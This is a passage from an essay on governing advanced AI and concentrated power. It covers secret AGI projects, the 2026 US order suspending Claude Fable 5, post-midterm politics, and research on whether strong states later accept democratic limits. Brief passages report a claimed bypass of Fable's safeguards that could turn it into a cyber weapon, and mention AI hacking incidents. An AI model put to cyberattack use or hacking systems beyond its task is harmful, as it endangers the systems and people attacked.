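Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher and lead writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, once thought the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He also thought openness about progress would make the race worse. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he says he has changed his mind on both points. He thinks he had not taken concentration of power seriously enough, and he now expects events to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power.

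He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for months while they use it to build stronger systems. A few dozen people would judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. The project's leaders would have a selfish reason to tell the president early. If an employee later revealed the project, a president who was already involved would see the employee as a traitor, but one who had known nothing might shut the project down.

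Kokotajlo also describes how the people in charge could come to refuse limits without having planned to. Suppose they make reckless decisions under pressure and the project succeeds anyway. If they then hand power back to the public, they may face a backlash and perhaps a trial, so they ask their AI how to avoid that. Supporters of centralisation who expect limits to come later need to answer this objection, because the emergency that justifies letting a small group act without limits is also likely to lead the group to do things it will want to hide.

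He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He writes that Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. Such secrecy shields a project from the people who are supposed to oversee it, but may do much less to keep it from its main foreign rival.

Kokotajlo would have companies report what their best internal systems can do, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those systems, and publish the case for believing they are safe. He opposes publishing the weights because terrorists could then use the systems. He admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, and he says he is not confident about any of this. His proposals are modest next to the danger he describes, but companies could adopt them without waiting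 for a central authority, and the same rules could apply to a government project if one ever starts.

### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 how much control it already has over AI. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so to comply it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

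The Commerce Department acted under export-control law. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the letter named no military-intelligence use.

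The legal basis is doubtful because the rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, found the government's general legal framework plausible. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

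The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in a statement (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*) that the issues it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also said the government had described the method only verbally.

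Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

This episode counts against the claim that nobody can govern AI while several companies are building it. With one letter, the government took a leading model away from hundreds of millions of users within hours, without having to merge or buy any companies. Such a letter would not work on a Chinese company or on stolen weights, so the claim may still hold internationally. Within the United States, though, the executive had plenty of power and very few rules about when to use it.

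The missing rules matter because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The order may have been an honest response to a real danger, but outsiders had no published standard to judge it by. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, provided that independent assessors tested them and the law protected companies from political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if Washington intends to keep switching models on and off.

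### Washington after the midterms

At the end of 2026, several private companies are still developing the most capable American AI, and the administration is not trying to merge them. On 29 September, President Trump and technology executives announced an accord. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to follow voluntary standards, work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and try to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

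On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the task force coordinates the government's approach to AI and must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, and the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Aschenbrenner wanted Senate-confirmed leaders for his Project, and the Senate had confirmed all four of the force's leaders, but for their other jobs.

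The force could be the start of a central authority, since it puts an intelligence chief in charge of AI and answers directly to the president. But so far its announced task is to coordinate. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", so he seems unlikely to take over the industry for the sake of safety.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next morning, Scripps News counted at least 228 seats for them in the House and 54 in the Senate (*Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants to slow AI development, later put the totals at at least 250 and 56. The new members take office in January 2027.

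On those totals, Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 40 in the House to override him, assuming every Democrat voted to override. Wiblin expects that to be very hard for any strong law.

Wiblin sees more chance for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models. There may also be large majorities for protecting whistleblowers and for making companies report incidents to Congress. Money for the government's AI testing centre could go into a budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto, and committees can question company staff under oath. Most of these measures would restrain the companies. Only one step on his list, the Senate's power to reject nominees,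 acts directly on the executive, and none would set a standard for future letters like the one Anthropic received.

Wiblin thinks it would take another shock, at least as alarming as the AI hacking incidents of 2026, to change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him. He expects that many legislators would then act knowing little about AI, and that the public would be angry enough to welcome restrictions for their own sake. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. Supporters of a central authority would probably get their best opportunity in the few weeks after such a shock, and Congress would be more likely to limit that authority if somebody had already drafted the limits.

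## What cross-country data say about building the state first

The case for putting an AI authority in charge now and limiting it later draws on the history of states. Several teams of political scientists have tested whether the order in which countries built their institutions affected how they turned out, some with data going back to 1789. They find little sign that building the state first makes a country richer. Their results for public services and the survival of democracies are more favorable to building the state first, but the samples behind them leave out the strong states that never became democracies.

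### Measuring which came first

To test the argument, researchers need dated measures of both state capacity and democracy. Tax revenue is the usual measure of capacity, but comparable tax figures for the nineteenth century are scarce. Many researchers therefore use V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of country experts to score, for example, how impartially officials apply the law. Others use physical traces of administration, such as land registers, or combine many indicators into one score.

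Measures of state capacity can rank the same country very differently. A government with a large army and corrupt officials has high coercive capacity but little administrative capacity. Hindsight may also bias expert scores, because someone rating the Prussian officials of 1850 knows how Germany turned out.

Democracy is hard to date too. One common rule counts a country as a democracy once it holds free and fair elections in which at least half of men can vote, even if no women can. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2015), in *State First, Then Democracy*, date Swedish democracy to 1914, while a summary of their University of Gothenburg research project, *Credible Enforcement before Credible Commitment*, dates it to 1922. The eight-year difference hardly matters for Sweden, which had kept land records since the sixteenth century, but it could matter a great deal for a country that built its tax office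 and its parliament in the same decade.

Even with perfect dates, researchers would find it hard to separate the effect of the order of events from the effects of a country's other features. They can often rule out fixed features, such as location, by comparing a country with itself before and after a change. That method doesn't work here because a country becomes a democracy for the first time only once, so nobody can observe the same country in both orders. Researchers have to compare different countries and adjust for the differences they can measure. The rich European countries that built their states first also had trade, schools and neighbours that poor countries today do not have.

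### Economic growth

Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues ran the broadest test in *One Road to Riches?* (2021), using data on about 180 countries from 1789 to 2019. They thought earlier researchers had often compared the wrong countries.

A fair test of building the state first has to include every country that delayed democracy, even those whose rulers never built a capable state or never gave up power. Comparing Denmark, which built its state before becoming a democracy, with Greece, which did not, leaves those countries out. A country with a weak state can become a democracy now, or it can remain an autocracy and hope that its ruler builds a capable state and then gives up power. If one such ruler in four built the state, and half of those later gave up power, only one country in eight would follow Denmark's path.

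Gjerløw and colleagues compared countries that had weak states when they democratised with countries that had strong ones. They also compared weak-state democracies with weak-state autocracies, which is closer to the choice a badly governed country faces. For some tests, they matched countries that had been similar beforehand. In case studies of Denmark and Greece, they used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries, to estimate how each country might have grown on a different path. Finally, they sorted countries' institutional histories into types, such as "state first" and "democracy first", and checked whether the type predicted growth.

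Researchers found little evidence for the sequencing argument in cross-country data. *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States* (2022) adds that democratisation seems, if anything, to help growth, including where the state is weak. *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development* suggests this is because voters may be the only people who can restrain a bad ruler when there is no competent bureaucracy to do it.

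Their finding doesn't prove that the sequence has no effect on growth, because estimates of nineteenth-century national income are rough for much of the world and could easily hide a modest effect. Gjerløw and colleagues also say that their research can't support conclusions about civil war or the stability of democracy. This seriously limits its use against Huntington, whose main concern was political order. The finding counts more directly against Fukuyama's claim that poor countries need political order and competent institutions before they can grow.

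Murphy and O'Reilly (2026), in *Sequencing institutional development*, followed 99 countries from 1975 to 2020 and checked whether changes in one institution helped to predict later changes in another. They found relatively little evidence that sequence matters overall, but it did seem to matter for state capacity and economic freedom. Increases in state capacity tended to come before freer markets, as in Spain and Taiwan. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical gap between countries) in capacity led to a rise of more than one standard deviation in economic freedom over 15 years.

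### Land records and public services

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya provide the best statistical support for building the state first. They start from free-riding, where people want roads and schools but would each prefer that somebody else paid. A state can solve this if it can see who has not paid and punish them, but voters are reluctant to give a weak state those powers. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya therefore expect a country that becomes a democracy early to stay at the capacity it already had. They quote the same sentence from Madison that Huntington did.

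To measure capacity, they use cadastres, which are official surveys of who holds each piece of land. A country scores points for every year in which it kept one before becoming a democracy:

| Type of land record | Share of the modern territory covered | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Under 75% | 0.25 |
| Written | Over 75% | 0.5 |
| Mapped | Under 75% | 0.75 |
| Mapped | Over 75% | 1 |

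Sweden's score is 335, from 0.5 for each of the 98 years from 1530 to 1628 and 1 for each of the 286 years from 1628 to 1914. (The paper describes the early records as covering less than 75 per cent of the country, which should score 0.25 a year and lower the total to about 311.) Sweden and Finland share the highest score. Greece has 37, Chile 9 and Senegal 0.

They then compared up to 66 democracies, adjusting for how democratic each country was, how long it had been a democracy and how developed its economy was. On average, countries that scored one standard deviation higher had infant mortality about 13 per cent lower and did 0.43 points better on Transparency International's ten-point corruption index. Among the 42 countries with results from PISA, the international school tests, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an average test result 11 points higher. According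 to the University of Gothenburg's summary, the version published in 2017 also concludes that countries with extensive enforcement capacity before democracy now have better public goods and less corruption.

These are worthwhile differences, but democracy also mattered in the same comparisons. Each extra point on the 21-point democracy scale was associated with about 19 per cent lower infant mortality, a larger difference than the estimate for a one-standard-deviation difference in land records.

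A larger problem is that D'Arcy and Nistotskaya included only countries that had been democracies for at least ten years by 2012. That restriction is reasonable for their question about how democracies perform, but it excludes every country that built a strong state and has not become a democracy. China, for example, is left out, so it can't lower the average for state-first countries. We therefore can't use this result to estimate what happens to a country that postpones democracy until it has built a strong state.

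The score also rises the longer a country takes to become a democracy. If two countries both finish mapping their land in 1800, and one becomes a democracy in 1850 and the other in 1950, the later democracy scores 100 points more, even if both kept equally good maps throughout. Maps kept under democracy might have been just as useful. The score therefore mixes the quality of the administration with its age and with how long the country went without democracy.

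Ireland tests the idea that countries that become democracies before building a strong state get stuck with a weak one. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya compare it with Sweden because, on the dates they use, both became democracies in 1922, when the Swedish state was strong and the Irish one was weak. Irish tax administration then stayed poor for decades, as their theory predicts. But a long fiscal crisis in the 1980s and early 1990s led to important reforms, and administrative capacity is no longer the main obstacle to taxation. Irish voters still resist higher taxes, so the theory may be right about attitudes. It was wrong about the administration, which did improve, though this took about seventy years.

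Two related studies show that the benefits of good administration can last for centuries. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2018) found that European states with more fiscal capacity between 1450 and 1800 collect more tax today. D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson (2021) followed land records in 159 countries over a thousand years and found that introducing them substantially raised modern incomes. Both results are good reasons to build a competent state, but neither study compares building it before democracy with building it afterwards.

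### Whether new democracies survive

A new democracy may also last longer if it inherits a working state. Andersen and Doucette (2020) tested this in *State First?* with data on 119 countries between 1789 and 2015. They distinguished control of territory (the share of the country where the government has effective authority) from bureaucratic quality (how rigorously and impartially officials apply the law).

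The study compared how often democracies broke down, based on each country's scores in the year it first became a democracy. After adjusting for income, oil, colonial history and region, it found that a country at the top of the scale for bureaucratic quality had a yearly risk of breakdown 6.3 percentage points lower than one at the bottom. Few real countries are that far apart. A gap of three-tenths of the scale would correspond to a difference of about 1.9 points. Over twenty years, a difference of that size matters, since a democracy with a 3 per cent yearly risk has a 54 per cent chance of surviving, while one with a 1.1 per cent risk has an 80 per cent chance.

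Control of territory had no robust effect. The estimated effect was beneficial but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it shrank after controlling for bureaucratic quality. The choice of measure may partly explain this, since a government can control its whole territory and still be unable to run a school. The result is still surprising, because control of territory is the part of state capacity closest to what Huntington feared new countries lacked.

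It is odd to cite bureaucratic quality in favour of postponing limits on rulers, because a country that scores well on it already has some. An official who applies the law impartially will sometimes have to refuse a minister. Andersen and Doucette's result supports having honest officials before the first election, but not giving unchecked power to the people who command them.

Andersen and Doucette followed countries over time and found that democracies whose administration improved after the transition also became less likely to break down, so capable officials did not have to be in place first. They are still cautious about elections in weak states, and conclude that the momentum of democratisation is unlikely to make up for a weak state. But their data give a new democracy good reason to start reforming its civil service, even if the ideal time to do so has passed.

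*State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience* (Kelemen and Knutsen, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Andersen, Knutsen and Svend-Erik Skaaning that separates military coups from takeovers by elected leaders. Merit-based hiring, impartial officials, low corruption and predictable laws made takeovers by elected leaders less likely to succeed, but did not prevent coups. Coercive capacity, which the study measured by control of territory and soldiers per head, protected against neither. Elected leaders, rather than generals, have led most recent breakdowns of democracy. A president who wants to stay in office illegally already commands the army, so making it larger does not help stop him.

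### Whether democracy builds the state

If democracies have better states, democracy may be the cause. Wang and Xu (2018) made this argument against the sequencing approach in *Awakening Leviathan*. Their 2015 presentation of the research covers up to 174 countries from 1960 to 2009. They measured capacity with a score that combines 24 indicators of administration, taxation and coercion. They compared each country's score before and after it became a democracy, adjusting for its scores in the previous four years because a state that is already improving may be more likely to democratise.

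Democracy raised the score by 0.022 in the following year. Most of each year's gain carries over into the next, so the gains add up to about 0.21 in the long run, with roughly half of that arriving within seven years. The long-run gain is about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation (0.86), which is worth having but would not turn a weak state into a strong one.

Wang and Xu suggest that competition for office explains the gain. A party that expects to lose power has reason to create rules and agencies that will bind its successors, even though they also bind the party itself. When they tested competition and mass participation separately, only competition had a clear effect, and that effect became uncertain when they tested both together with democracy.

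They also tried to rule out the possibility that something else improved both democracy and the state. Because countries often democratise in regional waves, they used democratisation in a country's region to predict its own. This produced an estimate nearly five times as large. Such a large increase is worrying, because a regional wave can strengthen states in ways other than democratisation. The prospect of joining the European Union, for example, encouraged both free elections and administrative reform in eastern Europe after 1989.

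The average may also hide an initial decline in state capacity. Bäck and Hadenius (2008), in *Democracy and State Capacity*, found a J-shaped relationship. Among very undemocratic countries, more democracy went with a weaker administration. In the middle range the two were unrelated, and among highly democratic countries more democracy went with a much stronger administration. They argue that a dictator can sometimes control officials from above, and an active public can control them from below. A regime that has started to open up may have lost some of the dictator's control before voters and newspapers can replace it.

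The J-curve is a problem for Carothers's gradualism, because a country that opens up slowly could spend years near the bottom of the curve. It also does little to support the sequencing argument, since a country that postpones democracy still has to pass through the same dip when it opens up, unless the delay has made the dip shallower.

How long a country has been democratic may also matter. In a V-Dem working paper, Leipziger treats a country's level of democracy and its years as a democracy as separate possible influences on its administration. *Democracy, Political Partisanship, and State Capacity in Latin America* found that democracy alone was not enough to strengthen the state in the region between 1995 and 2009. That result is less surprising given the slow gains Wang and Xu found, since many of those democracies were young.

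### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared.

| Study | Measure of the state | Outcome | Does the sample include strong states that stayed autocratic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gjerløw and colleagues | State institutions since 1789 | Economic growth | Yes |
| D'Arcy and Nistotskaya | Land records before democracy | Public services and corruption | No |
| Andersen and Doucette | Territory, and impartial officials | Survival and deepening of democracy | No |
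| Wang and Xu | 24 indicators combined | Later state capacity | Yes |

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya find that, among established democracies, those with older administrations provide better services. Gjerløw and colleagues find that waiting does not make a country richer on average. They could both be right if a good administration is valuable but most autocrats never build one. A prime minister who already has such an administration should look after it. An opposition leader under an autocrat who is not building one has little to gain by waiting.

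The studies also measure different outcomes. Land records could plausibly help a government fund clinics without making the economy grow faster. A study that counts soldiers may not reach the same result as one that measures whether officials take bribes. Studies that separate coercive power from impartial administration are more useful, because their results favour impartial administration.

### How often strong autocracies become accountable

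Someone considering an AI authority without limits most needs to know how often a strong, unaccountable government later becomes accountable and how long that takes, neither of which is among these outcomes.

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled the standard data on how autocracies end. The data cover 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as a ruling group, not an individual, so the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death. About half of the regime changes replaced one autocracy with another instead of bringing democracy, and many of the regimes were still in power in 2010.

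The wait depends on the kind of regime. In an earlier article, from 1999, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about fifteen, and single-party regimes about twenty-three. This counts against Huntington's hopes for single parties, because their regimes lasted the longest of the three.

These averages measure the time until a regime ended, not the time until a ruler accepted limits. Panama became a democracy after American troops removed Manuel Noriega in 1989, but Noriega had not agreed to any limits on his power. The data also barely measure legal limits. A king who let independent judges overrule him but never held an election would still count as an autocrat.

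In well-known successes, strong autocracies took about four decades to become accountable. South Korea's state dates from 1948, and its lasting democratic opening came in 1987, after a brief one in 1960. Spain held free elections in 1977, 38 years after Franco won the civil war. Taiwan first elected its president directly in 1996, 47 years after the Nationalist government moved there. Forty years is not a reliable estimate of how long the change usually takes, because it leaves out countries where the change hasn't happened, such as China, which the Communist Party has ruled for 77 years.

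Andersson and Teorell (2025) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword* that a strong state keeps an individual autocrat in power longer but makes his regime more likely to become a democracy. The autocrat lasts longer because his rivals are less likely to remove him by force. Knowing this, some of those rivals switch to supporting democracy peacefully, which raises the chance of a transition.

This is the best statistical evidence that building the state first can lead to limits on it later. But state capacity can raise the chance of democratization and still leave it low. Suppose a weak autocracy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year and a strong one has a 2 per cent chance. After thirty years, 26 per cent of the weak autocracies and 45 per cent of the strong ones would have become democracies, so most of the strong ones would still be autocracies.

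Carolien van Ham and Brigitte Seim found a similar split in 460 elections held under 110 authoritarian regimes between 1974 and 2012. Rulers with capable states were less likely to lose, because they could more easily rig the vote and repress opponents. When power did change hands, a capable state made real democratic change more likely, because the new government could carry out its promises. Building the state first therefore relies on the ruler eventually losing power, which a capable state makes less likely.

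Murphy and O'Reilly, however, found that past changes in state capacity did not help to predict later changes in democracy, and they conclude that a country does not need a strong state to democratise. Their disagreement with Andersson and Teorell may be partly because the two studies ask different questions. If capacity makes some transitions more likely but also helps many rulers to stay in power, its average effect could be close to zero. Murphy and O'Reilly's data also cover the collapse of Soviet power in eastern Europe, which led strong and weak states to open up politically at about the same time.

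Gjerløw and colleagues are more pessimistic than Andersson and Teorell. They say that few autocrats build working states and that those who do, as in China, are very reluctant to give up power. This is a judgement about well-known cases, not a statistical result. It is compatible with Andersson and Teorell's findings, because the ruler of a strong state can be determined to stay while his rivals become more interested in elections.

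Andersson and Teorell's explanation requires that the ruler still has rivals with enough support to make democracy a realistic alternative to a coup. An authority that could replace officials and soldiers with AGI might have few such rivals, so a higher rate of democratisation among strong states in the past would be very weak evidence about what such an authority would do.

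## Why some rulers with consolidated power later accepted limits

Suppose a ruler asks for ten years of unlimited power to build an army, a tax office and a police force, and promises free elections at the end. Even if he is sincere, after ten years he will control all three, and nobody will be able to make him keep his word. This commitment problem is especially serious for the sequencing argument, because people would have to give up their means of enforcing the promise years before it came due.

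Citizens also find it hard to make believable promises to rulers. They may offer to compensate an elite for giving up power, but once it has done so they have no reason to pay, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which explains the research that won Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's prize. A promise not to prosecute a retiring dictator has the same weakness, so a ruler who would like to retire may stay on because he doesn't trust his successors to keep it.

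In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that rulers have very seldom earned trust just by keeping their promises for years. A king who wants to borrow again next year has a reason to repay this year's loan, but that reason is much weaker if he may lose his throne in a war next month. Kings also turned on lenders they no longer needed. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a rich military order, in similar circumstances.

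North and Weingast look for arrangements that the main parties still have reason to keep after agreeing to them. The limits a powerful ruler accepts usually last only if someone can make him worse off for breaking them.

### Money from people who could withhold it

Some rulers accepted limits because they needed taxes. In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) use a model to argue that a government in need of revenue may defer to taxpayers' views on policy so that taxpayers pay more willingly. They also argue that taxpayers get better terms when they can move their assets elsewhere.

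An invented example shows why it matters whether taxpayers can leave. A landowner and a merchant each earn 100 a year in London. The landowner can't move his fields, so the king takes 50 from him whatever he thinks of royal policy. The merchant could earn 80 in Amsterdam, so he will leave if the king takes more than 20. The king now considers a war that each man would pay 10 to avoid. If he fights it, he can still take 50 from the landowner, but the merchant will leave unless his tax falls to 10. The king therefore has a financial reason to consult the merchant about the war, but not to consult the landowner.

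The merchant has this influence only because the king needs his money. A king with an oilfield could pay for the war with oil revenue and let the merchant leave. People with nothing to tax have no such influence either. Bates and Lien were writing about the rise of western Europe's parliaments, which mainly represented people with property.

Taxpayers may also lose this influence when the king finds another source of income. To turn it into a lasting limit, they have to gain control of something he will keep needing while he still needs them.

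### England after 1688

The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, were chronically short of money. By North and Weingast's figures, James I spent £486,000 in 1617 on an income of £450,000. Elizabeth I had sold a quarter of the Crown's lands, James sold another quarter, and Charles I sold the rest. Each sale reduced the Crown's future income. Parliament could vote new taxes, but it demanded limits on royal power in return, so the kings looked for money elsewhere.

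James I and Charles I of England sold monopolies and titles and forced people to lend them money. In 1617 James borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the loan came due, he refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew it. They did not get their money back until 1628. Charles collected customs duties without Parliament's consent, and by the 1630s these had almost made him solvent. He governed without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots forced him to call it in 1640, and civil war followed in 1642. North and Weingast think the opposition would probably have failed if Charles had had a standing army like those of the French and Spanish kings.

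When the monarchy returned in 1660, its quarrel with Parliament resumed. By 1688 James II had alienated even his own supporters, and he fled when the Dutch prince William of Orange invaded. Parliament offered the throne to William and his wife Mary, and it limited the Crown's powers. Only Parliament could now raise taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit how the government spent them. The Crown lost most of its power to make rules on its own and to dismiss judges who displeased it. The Bank of England, founded in 1694 to handle the government's loans, could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

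William had good reasons to keep to these terms. Parliament provided enough tax revenue for him to fight a major war against France, and it had helped to remove two kings in forty years. Parliament could not easily behave as the Stuarts had, because it could approve only spending that the Crown had proposed, and independent courts protected private contracts.

North and Weingast's main evidence is that the government then borrowed far more at lower interest rates. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £54.0 million in 1720, while the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1731. Borrowing far more would normally raise a borrower's interest rate, so they conclude that lenders had come to see the government as much less likely to cheat them.

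Several economic historians doubt that the constitution deserves so much credit. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688, because of wars and political instability. Gregory Clark examined returns on land and other private assets between 1540 and 1800 and found no sign that the revolution had made property more secure. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government more when Parliament was controlled by the Whigs, who had close links to its creditors. Charles II had also been able to borrow before the revolution, and owed lenders more than £1 million when he suspended payments in 1672.

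The amount of lending supports North and Weingast's argument better than the interest rate does. The government's debt grew more than sixteenfold in nine years, mostly during wartime, and lenders seem unlikely to have trusted James II with so much. But the taxes that would repay the loans may have reassured lenders as much as the constitution did.

Taxpayers who had refused money to the Stuarts paid much more to a government whose spending Parliament controlled. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) shows that annual tax revenue averaged about £3.6 million during the war of 1689–97, roughly double its level before the 1688 revolution, and about £12 million during the American War of Independence. The number of full-time tax officials rose from about 2,500 in 1690 to more than 8,000 in the early 1780s.

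England built most of its tax capacity after Parliament had gained control, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the sequencing argument. Some of the foundations were older, since Parliament had introduced the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, during the Civil War, and Charles II had replaced private tax collectors with royal officials. But no English king built a strong state, ruled it without limits and then agreed to share power. The Stuarts accepted limits, or lost their thrones, while they were still short of money. Prussia's rulers needed money for soldiers just as badly, but they had officials who could collect it, so they needed a parliament's goodwill less.

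### Fear of revolt

Parliaments full of rich men later gave the vote to poorer men who would want to tax them, and money doesn't explain why. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich feared revolution and couldn't placate people with money alone, because people couldn't trust them to keep paying once the threat had passed (the commitment problem).

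Suppose a country's total income is 100 a year. Under elite rule, the citizens get 30 and the elite gets 70. A revolt would succeed but destroy some of the country's wealth, so afterwards the citizens would get 60 a year and the elite nothing. The citizens can organise a revolt only in favourable circumstances, such as during a slump or after a lost war, which arise on average one year in five.

In a year when revolt is possible, the elite could offer the citizens all 100. But the citizens know that the elite will have no reason to pay once the danger has passed. They would get 100 in one year out of five and 30 in the other four, which averages (100 + 4 × 30) ÷ 5 = 44 a year. Revolting would get them 60 a year, so patient citizens revolt unless the elite gives them lasting power worth at least that much. The vote can do that, because voters can set taxes in quiet years too. The elite would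 rather extend the vote and keep up to 40 a year than lose everything.

(Impatient citizens might take the 100 and go home. With these numbers, they would do so if they valued a payment next year at less than about 71 per cent of the same payment now.)

The table compares this case with two others.

| | Revolt rarely possible | Revolt often possible | Revolt pays little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' yearly income under elite rule | 30 | 30 | 30 |
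| Citizens' yearly income after a revolt | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Years in which they can revolt | 1 in 5 | 3 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Average if the elite pays 100 in those years | 44 | 72 | 44 |
| **What the elite does** | Shares power permanently | Pays in dangerous years, keeps power | Concedes nothing |

When citizens can revolt in three years out of five, the elite doesn't need to share power. It can pay them 80 in each dangerous year, which raises their average to 60, as much as a revolt would bring. They can believe it will pay again because they will soon be able to threaten it again. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got Bismarck's welfare programmes long before it got a government answerable to parliament. German men could already vote, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018)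 corrected the paper's general proposition, but the example here doesn't depend on that proposition, since payments that average 44 are worth less than a revolt that brings 60.

In the last column, a revolt would leave the citizens with only 20 a year, perhaps because the army would fight harder or the war would ruin the economy. They get 30 under the elite, so their threat to revolt is not credible even in a year when they could organise. The elite therefore offers neither money nor votes, and it could even cut their income to just above 20 without provoking a revolt. The citizens are as poor as before and can organise just as often, but they have lost their bargaining power. A ruler who has consolidated control of the army has often put his citizens in this position, and a ruler with obedient machines might do it more thoroughly.

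The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that, under this theory, an elite that could make binding promises would never need to extend the vote, because it could promise lower taxes and the citizens would accept. In the Academy's simple version of the model, elites share power only because citizens don't believe their promises. Persuading citizens to trust a ruler's promise of future limits may therefore remove the pressure that would have produced real limits.

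### How often rulers conceded out of fear

Sweden fits the theory well. In 1917 conservatives defeated a proposal to let all men vote on equal terms. They gave way in 1918, after an economic crisis, large workers' protests and a revolution in Germany, which came a year after Russia's.

The British case is more disputed. Riots and unrest preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and a large demonstration in Hyde Park turned violent the year before the Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as saying that he wanted to prevent a revolution. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence.

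Competition between parties could explain the second reform. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal bill in 1866 and then passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the Act enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns, where the party was weak, but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where it was strong. This is a fair point, though politicians sometimes misjudge what will win votes. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes changed, not because of the danger of revolution.

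In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015 for signs that rulers had deliberately chosen to share power to prevent a revolution, recruit soldiers, beat a rival or end a deadlock. Depending on how he defined democratisation, at least one of these explanations probably fitted 22 to 39 per cent of cases. In 67 to 85 per cent, rulers had probably contributed to the outcome by making mistakes.

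Some rulers lost power through their own mistakes, without accepting limits in any ordinary sense. Louis-Philippe of France underestimated his opponents in 1848, and they overthrew him. Augusto Pinochet of Chile held a referendum in 1988 because he expected to win it, but he lost. Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and lost power after losing the war.

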